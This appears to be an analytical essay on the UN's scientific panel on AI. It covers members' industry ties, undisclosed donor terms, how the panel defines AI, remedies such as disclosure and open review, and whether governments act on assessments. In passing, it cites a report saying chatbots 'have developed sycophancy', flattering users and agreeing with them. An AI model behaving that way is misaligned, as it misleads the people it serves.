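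## Who sits on the panel, who pays and who frames the questions

Readers who would distrust a report because an OpenAI model had sorted its evidence can fairly ask about the people who wrote it too. Almost everyone agrees that assessors should be independent, but they disagree about from whom. In the UN negotiations, richer countries worried most about governments. Oweke reports wide agreement on also protecting the UN Panel from large technology companies. Since the Panel's first report came out, critics have also raised concerns about the donors who pay for its work.

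Without officials, a panel may lose track of pending decisions, and without company engineers, it loses inside knowledge of AI systems. Without donors, it depends on people who can afford to work unpaid.

The UN Panel has some ties to all three groups. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page shows that Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Banning all such ties would exclude many of the people who know the subject best.

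### Why experts on frontier AI often work for its makers

According to the July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and design most of the safety tests for their own models, while government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. A university researcher can test a model after its release but, unlike someone who works at the company, who might know, she rarely knows what data went into it or which safeguards the company tried and abandoned.

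The United Nations University (2025) recommended that scientific panels draw on private-sector insights while avoiding conflicts of interest. This is difficult because the job that gives someone those insights usually also creates the conflict. Three of the university's staff later helped to draft and edit the UN Panel's report.

By Oweke's count in June 2026, four of the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main jobs at large US technology firms. The Panel lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of the software company Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the Panel can be fully shielded from the industry, partly because some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable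 research.

One in ten is below the limit in at least one earlier proposal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) would have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, or 15–20% of a group. But counting only ties to large American firms leaves out other industry ties. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business, though he now directs a Chinese research laboratory.

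These ties matter even if nobody has done anything wrong. In a short history of open-source AI, the July report calls Meta's Llama models "powerful" and also mentions Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat. Current or former employees of all four companies sit on the Panel. The passage is poor evidence of bias, because a fair history could hardly leave out Llama or Qwen, and the report warns on the same page that nobody can withdraw such models once they are public. But readers can't tell whether any of those Panel members wrote the passage.

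The UN Panel may also get limited inside knowledge from its company members. None of the 40 members lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer, although both companies' models feature heavily in the debate over risk. Employees of other companies presumably have to keep trade secrets, so they can help judge evidence but may not be able to share what their companies know. Company review of drafts, as for the AI Safety Report, seems a better way to get facts about particular models, while full members can help more with interpreting those facts.

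### Who pays for the UN Panel

The July report acknowledges money and help in kind from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy set up by eBay's founder. A week later, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, argued that naming donors does not manage their influence. The July report does not state how much each donor gave, how much of it was money, or whether there were conditions. It also does not include declarations of the panel members' interests.

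They find the UN Panel's funding awkward because three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth are paying for a body that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel.

The donor governments have other links to the UN Panel. Two of its members are German, one is Japanese and one is Spanish. Spain's ambassador also helped lead the negotiations that created the panel. Some overlap was likely with members from 37 countries, and the General Assembly, not the donors, appointed them.

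Independent funding is hard to find in this field. Tech Policy Press has also received grants from the Omidyar Network, which has therefore supported both the UN Panel and a magazine that publishes the Panel's critics. The grants did not prevent the magazine from publishing this criticism, and the editors disclosed them in a note below the article by Tucker and colleagues, so readers can judge the tie for themselves.

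The dispute grew in September. Four days after the UN Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The newspaper called the Panel "supposedly independent". According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Someone has a conflict of interest if they have a reason to favour a particular result, whether or not they act on it. The members' jobs and the names of the Panel's donors are public, and the UN has acknowledged conflicts. The claim that any of this changed what the Panel wrote is an inference. Establishing it would require evidence, for example, that members softened a passage after a donor objected or dropped a subject that would have embarrassed a donor.

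The text of the brief cannot settle the matter either, because almost any finding would suit some investor, and anyone can construct a motive afterwards. The brief faults OpenAI for overlooking basic security, which an investor in OpenAI would hardly have wanted, but that criticism could help Anthropic. Salvaggio argues that warnings about existential risk are free advertising for the AI industry because they make its products sound powerful. Earlier drafts and a record of who worked on each passage would be much better evidence, but the UN Panel does not appear to have published them.

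### Whether a seat brings influence

A panel that refuses all company money can still leave out most of the world. The IPCC has spent decades trying to correct this imbalance among its authors. By its own counts, developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states) supplied 37% of the authors for its fifth assessment, 44% for the sixth and 51% for the seventh. That is a large increase, but these countries are still underrepresented, since more than four fifths of the world's people live in them.

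The political scientist Frank Biermann found in *Big Science, Small Impacts – in the South?* (2001) that global environmental assessments had influenced experts in India very little. A dispute over methane helps to explain why. An American government estimate put emissions from India's flooded rice fields at roughly ten times what Indian scientists measured in 1991. If India had relied on the American figure, it would have entered the climate talks looking like a much larger polluter.

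Better measurements could settle that part of the dispute, but not whether methane from a subsistence farmer's rice should count the same as carbon dioxide from a rich family's car, a question the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain raised in 1991. Local scientists need access to the numbers in time to correct them, and they need to join before the outline is fixed if they are to challenge how a problem is framed.

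The UN Panel has the most varied membership of the AI bodies. Eight of its 40 members are African, whereas only three of the 29 countries that nominated someone to comment on the 2026 AI Safety Report are in Africa. But its limit of two members per nationality does not cover where they work. Four of the eight Africans are professors in Europe or North America, and at least 11 of the 40 members have posts at American universities or companies, though only two are American.

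This is not necessarily a weakness, because a Senegalese scientist at Princeton may know both what officials in Dakar worry about and what the newest models can do. But she probably has less contact with officials at home than a scientist who works in her own country, such as Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda. A government that expected its region's seats to go to people who live there may also feel less well represented than the list of nationalities suggests.

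Government nominees can only comment on the AI Safety Report, whereas the UN Panel's members write their own report. Some members have clearly shaped the July report, which relies partly on their own research. Anna Korhonen, the Finnish member, co-wrote the paper behind its estimate that over 1,000 languages have the foundations they need for AI but remain unserved. Another member, Bernhard Schölkopf, co-wrote the article from which the report takes its explanation of why fluent writing is easier for AI than truthful writing.

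Members of scientific assessment panels often cite their own work, but those from countries that have published less research on AI have less to draw on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that evidence about AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies tend to cover large firms and formal jobs. Even a panel with balanced membership would therefore be reviewing research that underrepresents poorer and non-English-speaking settings, small firms and informal work.

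The July report does include some evidence from elsewhere. It describes machine translation into or from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry in the region could use that finding immediately. Outsiders cannot tell whether an African member proposed it or whether it would have been included anyway. Without published comments like the IPCC's, nobody can test members' influence as Crippa and Bayer did for the IPCC.

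### Who is missing from the definition of AI

Experts also frame a report by defining terms and choosing which subjects to cover. The UN Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and turn inputs into outputs with varying degrees of autonomy. Salvaggio objects that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems.

Salvaggio traces the omission through a series of official definitions. In 2019 the OECD described AI as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It removed both phrases in 2023. The EU put "designed to operate" back in its 2024 AI Act, but the UN Panel left it out and did not mention objectives. Salvaggio fears that officials who start from the Panel's definition will ask what AI does rather than what companies decided. Governments without their own AI researchers may have no other account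 to compare it with.

Salvaggio's best examples are sentences in the July report that treat AI as the only actor. In one, chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. He replies that companies trained their models in a way that strengthened this tendency and then released them. He also finds almost nothing about the workers who label data and moderate content, apart from a remark that human-labelled data is becoming a bottleneck.

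Salvaggio goes too far when he calls the people responsible "effectively absent" from the report. He praises one line, which attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, as a brief exception, but it is one of several. The report states that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and reports that further training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive. It also describes developers as decisive in choices about safety, in a passage on AI models that find security flaws.

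He is still right about the definition, and mostly right about the workers. The authors list data collection and annotation among the parts of the AI supply chain that need more study, but do not discuss the workers' pay or conditions. An official who reads only the definition and the executive summary could easily miss how much the companies decide.

Salvaggio partly blames the absence of "human-defined" on the views of Yoshua Bengio, who warns that AI systems may act in ways their designers did not expect. But the OECD had already removed the phrase in 2023, before the UN Panel existed. Avoiding it also makes scientific sense, because developers choose how to train a system without fully controlling what it ends up pursuing. A definition that mentioned only human-defined objectives would hide that problem. The Panel could meet most of Salvaggio's objection by adding that people choose the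 data, the training methods and the uses of AI, and that the resulting systems may still behave in ways nobody intended.

The UN Panel promises a "balanced" analysis, but McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already political. The Panel's July report warns that a few firms control AI, yet it treats countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and wider adoption as much of the answer. A country might build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

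The report acknowledges this danger, warning that countries using foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. McNeil objects that it does not recommend reforms to redistribute that control, but its mandate does not allow it to recommend any. It could have compared the likely effects of several options, such as publicly owned computing centres, stricter competition law, and the Global Fund on AI that Guterres has proposed. Instead, it suggests that the fund may help and says much more about widening access than about reducing companies' control, which favours widening access without formally recommending it.

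However, some governments want wider access to AI, as China's call for capacity-building suggests. A report that treated adoption mainly as a trap might please some scholars but seem less relevant to the governments it was meant to help.

### Disclosure, recusal, balance and open review

These disputes have different remedies, because a hidden investment, a missing region and a badly framed definition are different problems.

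| Remedy | Quality it mainly protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests and donors' terms | Credibility | The interest remains |
| Recusal from particular subjects | Credibility | The panel loses some expertise |
| Balanced membership | Legitimacy, and often salience | Equal seats may not bring equal influence |
| Open review | Credibility and legitimacy | It takes time and staff |

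The easiest remedy would be for the UN to publish the declarations of interest that members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already have to make. Tucker and colleagues compare three existing approaches. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and an IPCC committee reviews them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommend the fullest disclosure for the UN Panel. There is a precedent, since the ozone panels, which also serve UN members, already publish their members' declarations.

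Recusal works best for a narrow subject. In a brief about OpenAI, the member from Microsoft, a large investor in that company, could leave the wording to others and still answer technical questions. So could the members from Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI. That would leave 37 Panel members to write the brief. Recusal is much harder in a yearly report, where nearly every chapter affects the whole industry and these members would have to leave almost all of the writing to others.

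For the yearly report, balance matters more. The UN Panel's published selection criteria do not limit how many members can work for AI companies. A cap like the one in the Oxford proposal would prevent a future panel from drifting towards the industry. Balance should also cover members' beliefs. Tucker and colleagues do not doubt the members' integrity, but note that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of the most prominent members. Disclosing shares and salaries would not reveal this leaning, but members with other priorities might correct it.

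Open review lets people without a seat on the Panel contribute. If the Panel published a draft, a data worker in Nairobi could point out what it omits about her job. With open review, Salvaggio could have objected to the definition before 193 governments received it. The Panel would need to publish the comments with its replies, partly because companies can send far more comments than anyone else.

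Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work. This would make it harder for a donor to buy attention for a favourite subject, but the money could still come from the same few countries. Pooling also does not protect a panel from losing a large donor, as the IPCC's budget has suffered badly since the United States withdrew. A larger number of small contributions would help more, especially if some came from developing countries, whose governments wanted to guide the body more closely and would then have a share in it.

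## Whether the three qualities explain what governments do with an assessment

Publishing the UN Panel's declarations of interest and opening its drafts to outsiders would probably make it more credible and legitimate. But these changes would affect policy only if governments respond differently to an assessment when they find it sound, useful and fair. People who design assessment bodies often assume this, but researchers have rarely tested it.

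Clark, Mitchell and colleagues claim in *Information as Influence* that audiences' judgements of an assessment's credibility, salience and legitimacy determine whether they change "their thoughts, decisions, and behavior" in response to it. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) write more cautiously in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* that a minimum level of all three appeared to be necessary for influence but not sufficient. Under this weaker claim, a government may think well of an assessment and still do nothing, so a neglected report is not evidence against the framework, but an assessment that changed policy while clearly lacking one of the qualities would be.

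### How researchers arrived at the three qualities

The Harvard researchers who compared global environmental assessments at first expected influence to depend mostly on a report's content and how closely its authors worked with its users, and they paid most attention to credibility. After a first round of case studies, they decided that salience and legitimacy mattered too, and that the long process around a report mattered more than the report itself. They then went back to their cases to look for all three qualities.

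This is a sensible way to develop a theory but a poor way to test one, because a researcher who already knows that officials ignored an assessment and goes back to look for low salience will usually find someone who thought it irrelevant. Clark and colleagues say they wanted to explore propositions "rather than test hypotheses" and hoped that other scholars would do the testing. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, the 2003 article that many later studies cite, also came out of research at Harvard by several of the same people, so it is not independent confirmation.

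Of the nine case studies in the 2006 book, two concern international agendas, four concern national policy, and three concern local decisions, such as what farmers in Zimbabwe planted after a rainfall forecast. The editors chose cases for variety, and most of the local ones did not involve a global assessment. For comparison, scientists completed two or three international assessments a year on climate, ozone and acid rain alone between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. The nine cases can show how an assessment comes to matter, but not how often governments ignore assessments that they consider sound, useful and fair, because nobody drew a sample of assessments and followed all of them.

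The researchers also changed how they judged influence. At first they asked whether governments adopted policies they would not otherwise have adopted. Later they also counted changes in who took part in a debate, what those people believed and wanted, and how they framed the problem. This was reasonable, since assessments often work slowly and indirectly, but it makes failure harder to recognise because almost any large assessment changes somebody's beliefs. For example, projections of sea-level rise largely failed by the original standard because they had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawaii. They had some success by the later standard because they contributed to longer-term changes in both states.

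Some of the best evidence comes from paired comparisons. Liliana Andonova studied assessments that the European Union and the World Bank commissioned in Poland and Bulgaria. She attributed the two countries' different responses to differences in the assessment process, from collecting the data to writing the final reports. This supports the view that design matters, although the two countries differed in many other ways. The comparison between climate forecasts in the Pacific and in southern Africa has the same weakness. The Pacific had a centre that worked closely with local managers and southern Africa did not, but Cash and colleagues also cite research suggesting that southern African farmers may have lacked the means to act on a forecast, in which case trusting the forecasters more would not have changed what they planted.

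Two of the book's own case studies attribute the influence of assessments mostly to politics. Wendy Torrance asked why a 1985 climate assessment at Villach, Austria, transformed the international debate when earlier ones had not, and her explanation relies heavily on political context. Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the politics around them changed, not because the assessments did. Both findings are compatible with the weak version of the framework, but they suggest that the three qualities are a poor explanation of when governments start to listen.

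### What later studies found

Dunn and Laing interviewed more than seventy policymakers about urban water. The three qualities were a poor predictor of what they cared about, and credibility and legitimacy ranked much lower than relevance. Dunn and Laing proposed asking instead whether research is applicable, comprehensive, well timed and accessible. They acknowledge that this list in effect counts relevance twice.

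Interviews of this kind show what officials know they want, which may not be what affects their decisions. A water manager who sees only competent research, for example, has no reason to list credibility among her problems. Tangney (2017), in *What use is CRELE?*, replied that such evidence should not by itself decide what a framework is worth. He considers the three qualities flawed but thinks they point to the right priorities for using evidence in public decisions. This is a reasonable defence of the framework as a guide to what officials ought to value, but it gives less support to the framework as an explanation of what they do.

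A statistical study by Stephen Posner, Emily McKenzie and Taylor Ricketts found nearly the opposite. It compared projects around the world that had assessed ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as clean water. Legitimacy was more often associated with an effect on policy than credibility or salience was. Earlier research had been qualitative or had covered only a few cases, according to the University of Vermont's *Why does some research lead to changes in public policy*. The new study's result is a correlation, however, and people may be more inclined to call a study fair once their government has acted on it.

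Both findings could be right if officials rarely think about fairness until someone complains that it is missing. The settings also differed, since an engineer choosing a drainage system has fewer opponents to satisfy than a government deciding who may use a stretch of coast. International assessments of AI look more like the coastal case, so the finding about legitimacy is probably more relevant to them.

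Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the qualities, which Heink and colleagues called hazy. One team might measure credibility by checking whether an assessment was peer reviewed, and another by asking ministers whether they believed it. These measures can give different results. The UN Panel's first report apparently had no outside review, yet a minister could still believe it because she respects its authors.

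Much of the later literature applies the framework without testing it, so frequent citation makes the framework look better established than it is. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for example, takes quality, relevance and legitimacy as the key determinants of effective advice and examines how committee design affects them. In *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, Oliver and Pearce cite the 2003 article for the claim that the three qualities determine whether anyone uses evidence. They add that beliefs and values shape what people consider a problem and which evidence they think is relevant.

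No published experiment appears to have varied the credibility, salience and legitimacy of an international assessment and then recorded what governments did. Crippa and Bayer's survey experiment tested the reverse relationship, how IPCC authors respond to governments. No one seems to have surveyed governments on how they judge the AI Safety Report or the UN Panel, either. A researcher could show officials the same finding and vary only the description of who wrote it and how. This would show how procedure affects officials' opinion of the finding, but their survey answers may not predict what their governments decide.

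### Co-production, values and power

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics at Harvard, argues that societies work out what they know at the same time as how to govern themselves, a process she calls co-production. She rejects the idea that an institution can adjust the three qualities one at a time. The UN Panel's comparison of American and Chinese computing power can illustrate this. Counting by country makes the problem look like inequality between nations, which governments might address by building their own data centres. Counting by company would have made it look like corporate power and given competition regulators a larger role. The choice of unit also affects who seems to have expertise or a stake in the problem, and therefore which process looks fair. If Jasanoff is right, a panel cannot establish the facts and then add legitimacy by inviting more countries.

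Clark and colleagues accept part of this. They conclude that influential assessments involve the coproduction of knowledge, and Jasanoff co-edited a companion volume from the same research project. But Clark and colleagues use "coproduction" more narrowly, to mean scientists and users developing evidence together, which a well-run body can arrange. Jasanoff uses it for something that happens whether or not anyone arranges it. The narrower idea may be enough for people designing a panel if changing procedures usually changes how audiences respond. Andonova's comparison suggests that it sometimes does.

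Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in 2004 that science can make environmental controversies worse. Disciplines examine different parts of a problem, and their results can all be sound yet favour different policies. An economist who measures how AI raises productivity and a psychologist who measures how people come to depend on chatbots may both be right. More research gives both sides more good evidence, and it gives politicians a respectable reason to wait for the next study instead of defending their values in public. Sarewitz argued that people must settle their goals through politics before science can help achieve them.

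One of the Harvard case studies supports Sarewitz. Aarti Gupta examined negotiations on sharing information about genetically modified organisms, and found that governments could agree on how to produce and exchange the information only after they had resolved whether there was an environmental problem, and of what kind. Defenders of the framework can reply that an assessment that doesn't help to resolve such a disagreement lacks salience, because it answers a question that governments are not really disputing. They can also point out that evidence has narrowed some disagreements, such as the one over how much ozone CFCs destroy. But everyone in the ozone talks agreed that skin cancer was bad. Governments disagree more deeply about AI, including about how much freedom its users and developers should have, so Sarewitz's argument applies more strongly to AI.

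Clark and colleagues describe a blunter objection from scholars of international relations. If states mainly compete for power, each will assume that the others use scientific information to manipulate it. A government would first decide what it wants, then find whichever report suits it credible. Its judgements of credibility and fairness would be real, but they would result from the decision rather than cause it. The American refusal to back either AI assessment fits this account well, because the US government opposed international oversight of AI.

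The usual explanation for why assessments influence governments is that governments often do not know where their interests lie. An official can't tell how much a thinner ozone layer will harm her country without some estimate of how thin it will get. Clark and colleagues expect assessments to matter most when governments face a new or complicated problem and have not yet committed themselves, and least when governments have fixed goals or believe that others respond only to power. This is plausible, but it greatly limits what the three qualities can explain, because political conditions determine whether they can have an effect.

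### What the AI assessments have changed so far

A government may cite an assessment, which shows that somebody knew of it. Officials may also start to use its concepts or arguments, or make a decision that they would not have made without it. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* similarly distinguishes ideas that gradually become part of a policy community's thinking from findings that directly influence a decision. It notes that direct influence is very hard to demonstrate because so many other things affect decisions.

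Language shared by an assessment and a policy document is easy to find but can be misread as evidence of influence. *Honest advocacy for nature* traces the influence of the Lawton Review, a 2010 study of England's wildlife sites, on a government White Paper. Terms such as "natural capital" and "ecosystem services" appeared 64 times in the review and 242 times in the White Paper. The review may have persuaded the government to think in economic terms, but both texts may also reflect a fashionable idea. Interviewees attributed the review's influence to its rigour, favourable political timing, good use of language and its emphasis on the economic value of nature.

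The best evidence of the AI Safety Report's influence on government comes from California. SB 53, a 2025 state law on advanced AI, requires developers to report certain incidents, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. According to Brookings, the law's public reporting provisions cover four categories of risk and draw on both the AI Safety Report and a report on frontier AI that the state had commissioned. The AI Safety Report therefore seems to have gone beyond being cited and influenced the content of a law. But the state's own report might have led lawmakers to the same categories. Drafts of the bill and interviews with the people who wrote it could help show whether the AI Safety Report made a difference.

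California's state government had no seat on the Expert Advisory Panel and no part in producing the report. If lawmakers did rely on it, they did so without the ownership that defenders of IPCC approval consider so important. But they had little reason to think the process unfair to them, because many of the writers and most of the large companies involved were American.

Brookings also reports that the AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. The claim comes from a summary of a July 2026 meeting whose participants spoke anonymously, and the summary does not name the law. Chinese experts contributed to the AI Safety Report, so ideas could have travelled in either direction. The participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AI with general, human-level abilities.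 China may therefore have adopted the report's categories without accepting its more worrying arguments.

The British cabinet committee on AI is the closest thing to a changed decision. The prime minister announced it on the day he read out the AI Security Institute's letter, though the letter was not the only cause.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, gave governments their first chance to respond as a group to the UN Panel. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including over 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The main written outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

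UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". The first is that AI has great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit. The third is that governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage of AI development and use. The fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions the UN Panel's findings or the possible loss of control over AI.

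The emphasis on capacity as well as access resembles a point in the UN Panel's report, which attributes the divide between countries partly to unequal power to shape AI. But governments already held this view before the report came out. Brookings describes six months of consultations before the Dialogue, with more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The report was published five days before the Dialogue, so it could have reinforced the governments' view but could hardly have created it.

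The co-chairs' statement on human rights may also exaggerate how far governments agreed. EJIL: Talk! compared what delegations said and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China. Japan's and Türkiye's statements did not mention human rights either, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their positions on international human rights law. This looks like the kind of dispute Sarewitz describes, because a better study of AI's effects on privacy would not settle how much weight a government should give privacy.

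There are some signs that the UN Panel changed the discussion of AI. Several participants at the Brookings meeting thought its report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract and the way forward unclear. The European Union used the Panel differently. Its delegation argued that talks on AI need a "credible, independent scientific baseline", according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. A government can make this argument for having a scientific panel without accepting any particular finding.

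No government appears to have changed a law or a budget because of the UN Panel's report. This is weak evidence about the framework so far, because the report is only five months old and the Dialogue had no decisions to make. There may be little time to learn more, however. According to Brookings, the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more, in May 2027, while the Panel's mandate runs for three years. If the Dialogue's mandate is not renewed, the Panel could keep publishing its annual report after the meetings that governments created the report for have ended.

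### What would count against the framework

To refute the claim that all three qualities are necessary, researchers would need one clear case of a government that called an assessment unfair before making a decision, kept that view, and still changed its policy because of the assessment's findings. Suppose a country with no nominee on the AI Safety Report's panel objected to its exclusion, then stopped its hospitals from using open-weight models because of the report's evidence that users can remove their safeguards. Legitimacy would not have been necessary for that government. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes of the policy change, such as a hospital break-in or pressure from an ally.

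Defenders could respond that the threshold for legitimacy was very low in this case. Cash and colleagues allow for this, because they think thresholds vary between issues and over time. But if thresholds can vary this freely, almost any outcome fits the theory. A fair test would require researchers to decide how they will measure each quality, and what level counts as too low, before they know what the government does.

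Officials' opinions of an assessment might improve only after their government had adopted a policy that the assessment supported. That could also count against the framework, because the decision would probably have caused the improvement. To find out, researchers would need to question the same officials before and after the decision, which no existing study of international assessments seems to have done.

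Many respected but ignored assessments would make the weak version less useful, though they would not refute it. For example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol did not obviously doubt their technology panel's competence or fairness when they gave the treaty's fund far less than the panel had estimated it needed. If cases like this are common, the three qualities may only get governments to consider an assessment, while money and national interests explain most of what governments do next.

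Researchers could use the second Dialogue to test whether the three qualities explain what governments do with an assessment. Before the UN Panel publishes its first full report in 2027, they could ask delegations how sound, useful and fair they consider the Panel, and record their positions on a few subjects that the report will cover. A year later, they could check which positions had changed. If delegations that thought the Panel unfair had moved towards its findings as often as those that thought it fair, legitimacy would explain very little about why positions changed.
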